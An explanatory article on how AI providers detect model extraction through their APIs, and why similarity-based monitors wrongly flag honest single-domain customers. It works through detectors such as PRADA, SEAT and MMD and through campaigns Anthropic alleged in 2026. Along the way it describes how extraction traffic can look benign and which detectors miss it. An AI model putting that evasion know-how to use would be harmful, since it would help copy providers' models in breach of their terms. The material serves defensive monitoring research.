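# Telling legitimate narrow-domain API use from model extraction, and the false-positive problem for extraction detectors

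## What an extraction monitor sees and has to decide

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their large language models through an application programming interface (API), a fixed channel by which one program calls on another. A customer's software sends a piece of text, called a query or prompt, and the company's servers run the model and return an answer. The customer pays by the amount of text. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay on the company's servers, but anyone who keeps enough of the answers can train another model on them. Model extraction is querying a model through its API to collect answers and using them to train a copy of the model, or of one of its skills.

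Many of the monitors that providers run to detect model extraction check for queries that are unusually similar, numerous or narrow in subject. Honest customers with a single specialised use also send queries like these. For example, a firm whose product summarises radiology reports sends reports all day, thousands of them in the same template. Providers have to catch extraction without cutting off customers like this firm.

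### Distillation, permitted and not

Extraction relies on distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes distillation as a cheap way to move skills from a large model to a small one. The practice is legitimate in itself. Developers distil their own large models into smaller versions, and some, including OpenAI, offer distillation tools to business customers, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Distillation becomes extraction when it violates the provider's terms.

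*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the procedure formally. The attacker can submit prompts and read the answers, has no view of the model's insides, and can afford a certain number of queries, the query budget. From the prompts *x* and the target model's answers *y* the attacker builds a dataset *D*, then searches a family *H* of possible models for the student *M′* whose own answers differ least from the collected ones:

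$$M' = \arg\min_{M \in H} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}(M(x),\, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two answers. Each query adds one term to the sum. A single answer trains the student on only one input, so the attacker needs enough inputs to cover the skill.

The number of queries needed for extraction varies a good deal. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained a small student model that could at first solve 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Its score rose by 7.5 points with the answers to 1,000 queries, by 10.4 with 3,000 and by 15.9 with 10,000. A different student, which already had the skill and lacked only the answer format, gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing further from 900. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested four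 extraction methods with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. As the budget grew, the student's accuracy held steady or rose slightly under two methods and fell under the other two. So no fixed number of queries marks the point where extraction begins. A few thousand were enough to teach a narrow skill in Khilar's test, and a modest commercial product easily generates that much traffic.

### What a provider can observe

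A provider has a nearly complete record of its own side of the API, including the text of every query and answer, the number and timing of requests, the account's payment details, and the network addresses and device information sent with the traffic. Investigators can combine these records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says it used IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators to trace three campaigns to particular laboratories, and that the accounts in one campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

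Some of these records can be false or missing. Attackers pay with stolen cards and register under invented names. Requests sent through an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models in one place, may arrive with the user's metadata obscured, as the NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Khilar's study addresses the case where such links have failed and the monitor has only the queries.

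The provider cannot observe how a customer uses the answers. In its threat intelligence report of September 2026, Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from data vendors. The vendors had got them from intermediary services, which logged what their users typed. Those users presumably just wanted answers. The extraction happened later, in someone else's training run, so the provider could not have detected it by reading the queries as they arrived.

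Even when the attacker sends the queries, their text may not reveal the extraction. Liu and colleagues tested query detectors on two extraction methods in their benchmark. Two of the detectors recognised the method that generates queries from templates and follow-up questions. The other method draws its queries from a fixed pool of existing questions, and its traffic was largely indistinguishable from benign traffic. Both methods train a student model on the answers, but the detectors responded to how the queries were produced.

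Inspecting a suspected copy afterwards is of limited help. Some defences in the same benchmark plant a statistical signal in the answers that is meant to reappear in any model trained on them, but the signal did not consistently survive training. Another defence queries a finished model for signs that it was derived from another, but it did not reliably rank copies above unrelated models.

### The same prompt for a product, a test or a copy

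Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that it saw in distillation traffic. It tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to deliver insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. The company concedes that such a prompt may look benign on its own. The same query text could serve three different purposes. A firm that sells business analytics might put the prompt at the start of every request. A bank choosing between three providers might send it with 500 test cases and score the replies to evaluate the models. A rival laboratory might send it with 50,000 cases and train on the replies.

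The three customers differ in their purpose and in what their contracts allow, and the law outside the contract does little to clarify the distinction. Tiwari (2026) points out in *Learning or Extraction?* that a competitor can pay for access, keep within the rate limits, hold valid accounts and still extract. American copyright law requires a human author, so it doesn't protect a model's answers. Trade secret law fits poorly because the answers are available to any customer, although one appeals court has held that using a bot to gather public data on a scale no human could match may be improper. Tiwari calls contract the most direct tool. The major providers' terms forbid customers to train competing systems on the outputs, but they bind only the customer who accepted them, so someone who buys the answers second-hand may not be in breach. A provider can also license distillation, so two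 accounts could send the same traffic with only one in breach, and a monitor that reads only queries would score them the same.

### From traffic to an alarm

A similarity-based detector converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that queries with similar meanings are close together, and then measures the distances between embeddings. For example, "I can't log in" and "reset my password" are close to each other, while a question about tax law is far from both.

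*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that judges queries in batches, called windows. A window may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service over a short interval. The detector compares the window with reference traffic, which consists of past queries that the provider presumes benign, and computes a score that grows with the distance between the two. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Liu, Guo and Dong set the threshold by comparing batches of benign queries with one another and taking the score that 95% of those comparisons stay below, so they need no examples of attacks.

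They state the aim as a constrained maximisation. Let $P_b$ be the distribution of benign queries, $P_a$ that of attack queries, and $\rho$ the attack's share of the window *T*. The detector should make

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid T \sim (1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a]$$

as large as possible while keeping

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid T \sim P_b] \le \alpha .$$

The upper quantity is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacking units that the monitor flags. The lower is the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign units it flags, and $\alpha$ is the highest FPR the provider will tolerate.

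Two further rates describe what the provider's staff will find when they open the list of alarms. The base rate is the share of all monitored units that are attacks, and precision is the share of flagged units that are attacks. An invented provider with 1,000 accounts, 20 of them extracting, shows all four:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting accounts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
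| Honest accounts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 20 in 1,000 accounts, or 2%. The true positive rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is 18 out of 67, or about 27%, so nearly three of every four flagged accounts belong to honest customers, even though the monitor correctly classifies 95% of honest accounts. Precision depends on the base rate, which the provider does not know.

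A false-positive rate also means little without its unit. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 0.3% per window of 1,500 queries for their detector. Khilar aims for false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, where each week covers traffic from many accounts. A provider can't tell from either figure how many customers it would wrongly accuse in a year.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026

The TPR depends on what attacks look like, and most of the public detail about real attacks comes from the providers. Anthropic has published the most, but its figures are allegations against competitors, based on its own logs and attributions. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents the September figures as Anthropic's allegations. US agencies made similar accusations that month, which China's Ministry of Commerce called groundless (The Straits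 Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*).

In February Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together collected over 16 million exchanges (each a query and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and mentioned more than 3,500 accounts. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) describes a letter to two US senators, also about Alibaba, that came between the two reports. The last two columns below are calculated by division.

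| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | period not stated |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June (June letter) | over 28.8 million | about 25,000 | about 1,150 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, May to July (September report) | over 151 million | more than 3,500 | about 43,000 | about 470 |
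| Zhipu, ten days in June (September report) | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April (September report) | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 270 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days (September report) | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | about 6 |

On these figures, an account in the Alibaba campaign described in the September report sent more than sixty times as many queries as an account in the February campaigns. The figure of 43,000 queries per account is rough because Anthropic gives the 3,500 accounts alongside the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and elsewhere mentions a first pool of nearly 5,000. Dividing by 5,000 lowers the figure to about 30,000. The June letter covers part of the same period and yields 1,150, so the result depends heavily on which accounts the company counts. Query volumes per account still vary widely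 whichever count is used. A casual chatbot user might send six requests a day, the rate in the Moonshot case.

The campaigns also differed in how they produced their requests. Anthropic says that Alibaba's pipeline put the same prompt into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, so all the requests shared that text. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations with its own models, and the Moonshot accounts in the last row relayed live requests from Moonshot's customers. Both kinds of query originated with real people and vary accordingly. According to the February report, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic lists high volume in a few areas and repetitive structure among the hallmarks of distillation, and these describe the Alibaba case far better than the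 Moonshot relay.

These are all campaigns that the company caught. Extractions that no one noticed go unreported, so the published cases probably overstate how conspicuous attacks are. Missed extractions also make claims of success uncertain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, but an exact figure would require counting the harvesting that still gets through.

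### Unit, comparison and response

The designer of an extraction monitor has to choose whether it judges single queries, single accounts, or groups of accounts. A single query carries too little evidence, as the data analyst prompt shows. Judging each account separately suits the Zhipu case, which had thousands of exchanges per account, but would probably miss the Moonshot relay, where each account did almost nothing. Pooling many accounts combines the evidence of a campaign spread across them, but it also includes other users' queries, so an alarm flags a group in which most people may be innocent.

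The provider must also choose what to compare the unit with. The radiology firm's traffic is far from the average for a general-purpose service but close to the firm's own traffic last month, and probably close to that of other medical software companies. The same week of queries can therefore score as an extreme outlier or as nothing unusual, depending on the comparison. Each choice has a drawback. Comparing customers with their own history, for example, can hide an attacker who has been extracting for a month, because his current traffic resembles his past traffic.

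A provider also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Anthropic says that it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident of a distillation campaign, and that it may demand proof of identity when it sees signs of possible abuse, such as unauthorised resale. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes using classifiers and API-level protections alongside investigations of coordinated attempts. Khilar would have an alarm only direct a human reviewer to a short list of accounts. The milder the response, the more false positives a provider can tolerate. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, says that AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. According to ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI takes enforcement action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts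 each week for unauthorised distillation. If one in a hundred of 10,000 such accounts were honest, a hundred legitimate customers would face enforcement every week.

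## Why a single-domain customer looks like an attacker

Researchers built the first similarity-based detectors to protect image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Attackers rarely had enough real pictures of the right kind to copy such a model, so they altered the ones they had to make more. The alterations left regular patterns in their traffic, and the detectors look for these patterns. A legitimate single-domain customer, whose queries nearly all concern one subject or task, produces similar patterns without altering anything.

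### The spacing between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector of that name that examines how far apart one customer's queries lie. For each new picture, it finds the nearest earlier picture from the same customer that received the same label, and records the distance. To save memory, it compares new pictures only with a growing subset of the old ones, which leaves out pictures that nearly repeat one already in the set. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, the detector drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and measures how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic,

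$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

where $d_{(1)}, \dots, d_{(n)}$ are the distances in ascending order, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ depend on the values one would expect in a sorted normal sample. *W* lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. The detector raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold δ.

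Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between a customer's honest queries to do the same. An attacker who makes each artificial picture by moving a fixed step away from an earlier one keeps producing the same few distances, so their distribution has spikes. In tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs, the detector caught the previously published attacks without false alarms, as long as the threshold suited the model.

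The same study also simulated an honest customer, a self-driving car that photographs a road sign repeatedly as it approaches. The researchers submitted 207 sequences of 30 pictures, with each sequence showing one sign from a decreasing distance. Pictures within a sequence lay close together and different sequences lay far apart, so the distances no longer followed a bell curve. To avoid false alarms on traffic signs, the researchers had to lower δ to 0.87, compared with 0.96 for digits. At 0.87, the detector missed one of the researchers' own attacks. At 0.94, it caught that attack but raised many false alarms on the car's sequences. The researchers concluded that PRADA perhaps cannot be deployed reliably in all settings.

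A firm that summarises radiology reports has the same problem as the car. Most of its reports concern chest X-rays and lie close to an earlier report, while reports on less common scans lie far from anything the firm has sent before. If 80 of its first 100 distances are around 0.05 and the other 20 around 0.6, their distribution has two peaks with little between them, and *W* drops. This drop comes from legitimate use, because the hospitals the firm serves have patients with both common and uncommon complaints.

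### Similar pairs and near-duplicates

Khilar points out that PRADA and a later detector, SEAT, both analyse one account at a time. SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, counts pairs of very similar queries within an account. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), it uses a specially trained encoder and relies on the observation that extraction queries often differ from benign ones in how they resemble each other. Two queries count as a similar pair when their embeddings are close enough, and an account with too many such pairs triggers an alarm.

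A templated support bot quickly accumulates similar pairs of queries. Suppose a shop's customers ask 20 kinds of question, all equally common, and two questions of the same kind count as similar. A thousand queries form 499,500 pairs, of which 24,500, or about 5%, are similar. Someone who asks a general assistant a thousand unrelated questions might produce almost none. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of queries, so if the bot's traffic doubles, a detector that counts similar pairs will find about four times as many.

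Near-duplicate detection began as a defense against adversarial examples, not model extraction. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and finding one through an API usually means submitting thousands of small variations of the same picture. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries and computing each new query's mean distance to the 50 nearest stored ones. A mean below a set threshold counts as a detection, and the provider may then close the account. They chose the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it if the pictures arrived in random order. One standard attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while another needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377.

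Chen and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise variations of a picture by placing its rotated, shifted or brightened copies close to it. A similar encoder for text would place the queries of a medical coding firm, which turns clinical notes into billing codes, very close together. Two of its queries may differ only in whether the patient broke the left or right wrist, but the firm needs both answers because the codes differ. Once it has sent 50 notes about wrist fractures, every further one is likely to fall below the distance threshold. Many chat applications have a similar problem because they resend the whole conversation with each turn, so each query is a slightly longer copy of the one before.

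Changing a detector's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) observe that designers of near-duplicate detectors typically choose encoders and thresholds by hand, keeping whatever works in their experiments. They derive upper limits on the share of attacks that a broad class of these detectors can catch, and these limits depend on the encoder and the kind of data. A threshold that works for unrelated photographs may therefore fail on clinical notes.

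An attacker also has less reason to send near-duplicate queries when extracting a model than when searching for an adversarial example, because a student model learns little from the fiftieth answer about a broken wrist. The medical coding firm has to send every note its clients produce, so it may well send more near-duplicates than someone copying the model's medical coding ability.

### How the image detectors fared on text

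Liu and colleagues, who proposed the window detector that compares traffic with past benign queries, also tested PRADA and SEAT on text. They used fourteen pairs of query sets, each with one extraction set and one benign set. The benign sets included medical questions put to a chatbot, film reviews and news items. Each came from a single source, so it resembled a single-domain user's traffic more than a general user's. The results below use each detector's original scoring, applied to whole streams from one user.

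| Detector | Reported earlier on images | Honest text streams flagged | Attacking text streams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | false-positive rate of 0 to 0.6% | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| SEAT | false-positive rate below 0.05% | 14.3% | 15.0% |

PRADA flagged honest users slightly more often than attackers. If 2% of a provider's accounts were extracting models, attackers would make up 1.9% of the accounts PRADA flagged and 2.1% of those SEAT flagged, so a reviewer would find about as many by checking the same number of accounts at random.

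These figures come from researchers presenting a rival detector, and their honest streams were sampled from datasets, not taken from the logs of paying customers. Still, the figures leave little doubt that success on images does not carry over to text without changes, and several differences between image and text traffic help explain why.

Extraction attacks on text models seldom alter a query by a fixed step. The attacks in the study took their queries from Wikipedia passages, standard reading-comprehension questions, templates and generated medical questions. People wrote much of that material for ordinary purposes, so the distances between queries may not show the spikes that PRADA detects. Legitimate queries also cluster by template and topic, which can distort the bell curve as the road signs did. In addition, PRADA compares a picture only with earlier pictures that received the same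 label, but a language model returns free text instead of a label.

Attacking text may also be either more or less repetitive than honest text. Liu and colleagues tested this with an adapted version of SEAT, which scores a window of queries by the share of query pairs that are similar. When the adapted version flagged only windows that deviated in the direction expected of an attack, it caught 64.3% of windows made up entirely of attack queries. Catching all of them in nine of the fourteen test pairs and none in the other five would give the same rate. When it flagged deviations in both directions, it caught all of them, but its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 13% of windows. A monitor that flags unusual variety as well as unusual repetition accepts a narrower range of behaviour from honest customers.

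The adaptations helped considerably. With a threshold fitted to benign traffic from the same source, PRADA flagged 7.3% of honest windows and 77.8% of those containing only attack queries, while SEAT flagged 13.6% and 100%. Much of the original failure therefore came from the decision rules rather than the distances. SEAT's false-positive rate still varied widely by subject. It flagged none of the honest windows of yes-or-no questions in one benchmark, but 44% of those made from news items. The average alone would therefore understate how often a customer who processes news is likely to be flagged.

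Judging queries one at a time does not avoid the problem. The study also tested two methods that score each query by how abnormal it is, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack query scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. DATE, which trains a language model to detect anomalous text, reached 49.5%, about the same as guessing (50%). Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of benign traffic while allowing for that traffic's spread, reached 70.1%. An earlier study had reported at least 97.6% for it on the easier task of recognising requests outside a system's intended use.

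### Three honest customers and Anthropic's hallmarks

Providers see signs of extraction that these academic detectors do not measure. Anthropic lists three hallmarks of a distillation attack: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model. The table applies them to three invented customers, each with enough business to send tens of thousands of queries a week.

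| Customer | Volume in a few areas | Repetitive structure | Content valuable for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical coding firm | Yes. Every query turns a clinical note into billing codes. | Yes. The same instructions surround each note. | Partly. The answers would help to copy this one skill. |
| Contract-review tool | Yes. Every query concerns a contract. | Partly. The instructions repeat, but the contracts vary. | Yes. The answers contain long, reasoned analysis. |
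| Templated support bot | Yes. Nearly every query concerns orders and refunds. | Yes. Many queries differ by a few words. | No. The answers concern one shop's policies. |

All three customers share the first hallmark, because it is a feature of specialised use as well as extraction. The second is nearly as common, since a company that builds a product on a language model normally writes its instructions once and sends them with every request. Of the three customers, only the support bot can be told apart from an attacker, and only by the third hallmark.

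A measure of distance is not enough to judge which requests are valuable for training. Anthropic says that the three campaigns it reported in February 2026 targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps. Legitimate customers pay for the same abilities. Anthropic also describes two narrower kinds of request in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as the reward signal in training another model. Legitimate customers make similar requests. A contract-review tool asks for the reasons behind each warning because a lawyer has to check them, and a call centre may have the model grade staff conversations against a checklist.

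In Anthropic's own example of a clear pattern, tens of thousands of variations of the same prompt arrived across hundreds of coordinated accounts. None of the three customers would normally use accounts this way. A medical coding firm, for example, usually has one account, or a few under the same company name. A monitor that analyzes only the text of one account's queries can't detect this difference, so its score omits the evidence most likely to clear the firm.

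### The rarer the specialism, the larger the distance

The detectors described so far compare an account's queries with each other. Others compare them with other customers' queries or with the model's training data. *SAME* (2023) does the latter for images. It hides part of an image, fills the gap using a network trained on the protected model's training data, and uses the reconstruction as part of an anomaly score. The network should do worse on unfamiliar kinds of images, so a customer with unusual images would score as more anomalous whatever their purpose.

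We can calculate exactly how anomalous a single-domain user is compared with the whole customer population. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two sets of embedded queries. It uses a kernel, a function that gives each pair of queries a similarity, which is high when their embeddings are close and low when they are far apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two sets.

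Let *A* be the queries in one domain and *R* all the rest. Write *a* for the average similarity within *A*, *r* for the average within *R*, and *c* for the average between a query in *A* and one in *R*. The squared MMD between the domain and the rest is then

$$D = a + r - 2c .$$

Now let the domain make up a share *w* of all traffic. A query chosen at random from the population *P* comes from *A* with probability *w* and from *R* with probability 1 − *w*. Two such queries have an average similarity of

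$$w^2 a + 2w(1-w)c + (1-w)^2 r ,$$

and a query from *A* has an average similarity to the population of

$$wa + (1-w)c .$$

Suppose that a customer works only in this domain and that his queries are typical of it. His squared MMD from the population is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,P) &= a + \left[w^2 a + 2w(1-w)c + (1-w)^2 r\right] - 2\left[wa + (1-w)c\right] \\
&= (1-w)^2 (a + r - 2c) \\
&= (1-w)^2 D .
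\end{aligned}$$

The factor (1 − *w*)² arises because the population already contains the customer's domain. The more of that domain it contains, the closer it is to the customer.

| Domain's share of all traffic | Customer's squared MMD from the population |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 *D* |
| 20% | 0.64 *D* |
| 5% | 0.90 *D* |
| 1% | 0.98 *D* |

If half of a provider's traffic is programming, a customer who sends only programming questions has a squared distance from overall traffic equal to a quarter of the squared distance between programming and everything else. For a customer whose domain makes up 1% of traffic, the corresponding fraction is 98%. If *D* is the same for both domains, the honest specialist in the rare field therefore scores nearly four times as high as the honest programmer, even though both are doing the same thing, sending questions from only one domain.

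The formula does not include the customer's purpose. An attacker who copies programming skills with typical programming questions also scores 0.25 *D*, far below the honest specialist. Any threshold low enough to catch this attacker would also flag the medical coding firm, again assuming that *D* is the same for both. This is a problem for providers because Anthropic says its attackers wanted programming skills, among others, and honest customers also use those heavily.

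In practice, *D* varies between domains. Queries in a domain with a narrow vocabulary have a higher average similarity *a*, which raises *D* if the other averages stay the same, so a field that is both rare and technical may be at a disadvantage on both counts. Most customers are also narrower than their domain. For a firm that sends only wrist-fracture queries, *A* should stand for that kind of query rather than all of medicine, which makes its share *w* tiny. The formula still holds with a new *D*, and the firm lies at almost the full distance. Even a programmer can be in this position if his product only converts dates from one format to another.

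A detector becomes more likely to flag such a customer as it collects more queries. The usual estimate of squared MMD averages zero when two batches come from the same population, and (1 − *w*)² *D* when one of them comes from the specialist. Larger batches reduce the random variation around these averages but don't change the gap between them.

### Whether extraction covers a domain more evenly

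A defender of similarity monitoring can reply that an attacker and a specialist customer spread their queries differently within the domain. An attacker has reason to spread them evenly, because they have to cover the whole skill, while a customer's queries follow demand. A medical coding firm that works for orthopaedic clinics mostly sends fracture cases and rarely a skin disease, whereas someone copying the model's knowledge of medical coding would want both.

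*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues that logs each user's queries and tracks how much information the user has gained and how much of the input space the queries cover. They demonstrated it on decision trees and neural networks. If a model's input is a table with a few columns, a monitor can divide the input space into regions and count those the queries reach. Language has no such list of regions, so a text monitor must estimate coverage from embeddings.

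The direct evidence on text is discouraging. Liu and colleagues tested the coverage score from CAP, a defence designed to distort the answers given to suspected attackers, as a passive detector. It flagged 1.9% of honest users and only 21.4% of attackers, though this was better than PRADA. An adapted version that looked only for deviations in the direction expected of attackers, presumably wider coverage, caught 28.6% of windows made up entirely of attack queries, equivalent to four of the fourteen pairs. Allowing deviations in both directions raised this to 100%. If the expected direction was wider coverage, most of the extraction sets covered less of the embedding space than the honest queries did.

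One of the fourteen pairs closely matches the reply because both the attacker and the honest users asked about medicine. The attacker generated questions to explore the subject, and the honest queries came from medical conversations with a chatbot. All seven adapted detectors flagged every window of pure attack traffic, so the two kinds of medical question differ measurably. On honest medical windows, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% for the MMD detector to 40% for the coverage score, the signal recommended in the reply. The honest windows also included questions from a general pool, and none represented a firm with one template, so we can't tell from the experiment whether such a firm's queries would lie closer to the pool or to the attacker's queries.

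*Let Them Steal* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. It describes a honeypot, a defence that steers suspected extractors towards low-value knowledge. The honeypot acts only when three signals coincide and the score passes 0.60. In the medical domain, an attacker who adapted his questions to the answers scored 0.86 on average. For a simulated researcher who sent long technical queries, 95% of scores were at or below 0.53, and none triggered the defence. These results suggest that combining signals can separate systematic exploration from heavy but ordinary use.

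*Let Them Steal* simulated honest sessions of only 50 queries each, however, and one component of the score grows with session length. That component adds at most 0.07 after 50 queries. At the same rate, it would add up to 0.7 after 500, and a medical coding firm might send more than that in a morning. The other two signals might still keep the firm from being flagged, but the simulation doesn't test this. It also doesn't show how much of the attacker's higher score came from his coverage of medicine.

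Some legitimate work covers a domain evenly by design. A publisher that has the model draft an entry for every drug on a national list will cover pharmacology more thoroughly than most attackers would. Extraction, meanwhile, can be uneven. The alleged Xiaomi replays and Moonshot relay drew on real users' requests, so they would have collected many answers to common questions and few to rare ones, as a legitimate business does. Uneven coverage alone is therefore not enough to clear an account.

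## Choosing the traffic a customer is compared with

A medical coding firm whose traffic looks unusual among all of a provider's customers looks ordinary when compared with its competitors' traffic or its own past traffic. The provider can therefore remove many false alarms by changing the reference traffic without changing the detector, though every choice of reference also causes the detector to miss some attackers.

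Fraud analysts have also faced this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes two methods that Bolton and Hand recommended in 2001. Peer group analysis compares the weekly amounts on an account with those on similar accounts, and break point analysis looks for changes within a single account. An extraction monitor can make both comparisons using query text, and it can also compare an account with all customers. The table shows the expected results for five invented accounts.

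| Account | All customers | Same domain | Own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical coding firm, unchanged for a year | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The same firm, launching a contract-review product | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| New medical coding firm | Alarm | No alarm | No past |
| Attacker in his third month of copying medical coding | Alarm | No alarm if his queries resemble the firms' | No alarm |
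| New attacker copying programming with typical questions | Perhaps no alarm | No alarm | No past |

### All customers, one domain or one account

Comparing an account with all customers works from the account's first window of traffic, because it requires no prior information about the account. It avoids flagging general-purpose assistants, whose many users resemble the population as a whole. As explained earlier, it is most likely to wrongly flag customers in rare specialties, and it can miss an attacker who asks typical questions in a popular field.

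Comparing customers with others in the same domain avoids flagging legitimate specialists, but the provider has to decide who belongs to the domain. It can ask customers what they do, but an attacker can easily lie. It can also infer the domain from the queries, but this is partly circular. If the monitor picks the accounts with the most similar queries as peers, and then measures how similar the queries are, almost every account passes. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022) groups hospitals by the services they provide or the patients they serve, and then compares the mix of billing codes within each group. An API provider could likewise group customers by verified line of business and then compare their query text.

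The hospital study counts a hospital as a peer only if its similarity reaches 0.8. It lets the group size vary because a fixed size could bring in dissimilar hospitals and skew the comparison. Suppose a medical coding firm has three real competitors on the platform. In a peer group of twenty, the other seventeen would be in different businesses, and the firm would look unusual beside them. A similarity cut-off would leave three peers, which is a weak basis for a threshold. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review* (2026), also about health-care billing, warns that a weak definition of peers can make a clinic's specialism or mix of cases look like abuse.

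The same reference also helps an attacker inside the domain if his queries resemble the domain's usual traffic, but they may not. In the medical test described earlier, the detectors distinguished the attacker from the honest users even though both asked about medicine.

Comparing an account with its own past avoids flagging customers whose traffic is stable, however unusual it is. But it flags a customer who launches a product, takes on a large client or rewords the instructions that accompany every request, since the new wording shifts all the embeddings at once. It also misses an attacker who has been extracting since the first day. New accounts have no past to compare with. Anthropic says that it often bans distillation accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign, and a monitor that acts so early has to rely on some other comparison.

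A provider can use several references but should keep their scores separate. The billing study of 2026 reports a clinic's distance from its peers separately from its movement over time. An honest specialist is usually far from the population but moves little, while a programmer's account taken over for extraction may be close to the population but move suddenly. Adding the two numbers could give both accounts the same score.

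The reference traffic that the large providers use is unknown. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, notes that their methods are not public and relays Anthropic's claim that its classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Nobody outside the company can tell how often those classifiers would wrongly flag a specialist customer without knowing the reference traffic and the composition of the test traffic.

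### The MMD detector

Liu and colleagues publish the full design of their window detector. It takes its embeddings from a small public encoder and scales them to a fixed length. It then measures the similarity of two embeddings *x* and *y* with a kernel that averages four bell-shaped curves. In the usual notation,

$$k(x,y) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2(c\sigma)^2}\right),$$

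where σ is the median distance between benign embeddings. The narrow curves respond to near-duplicates and the wide ones to shared topics.

For a batch *X* of *m* queries and a batch *Y* of *n* queries, the estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}_u^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two sums omit the comparison of each query with itself, which would inflate the similarity within a batch. To judge a window *T*, the detector draws 20 reference batches $R_1, \dots, R_{20}$ of the same size from the benign pool and averages the results:

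$$s(T) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{\ell=1}^{20} \mathrm{MMD}_u^2(R_\ell, T).$$

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the squared MMD over 1,000 pairs of benign batches.

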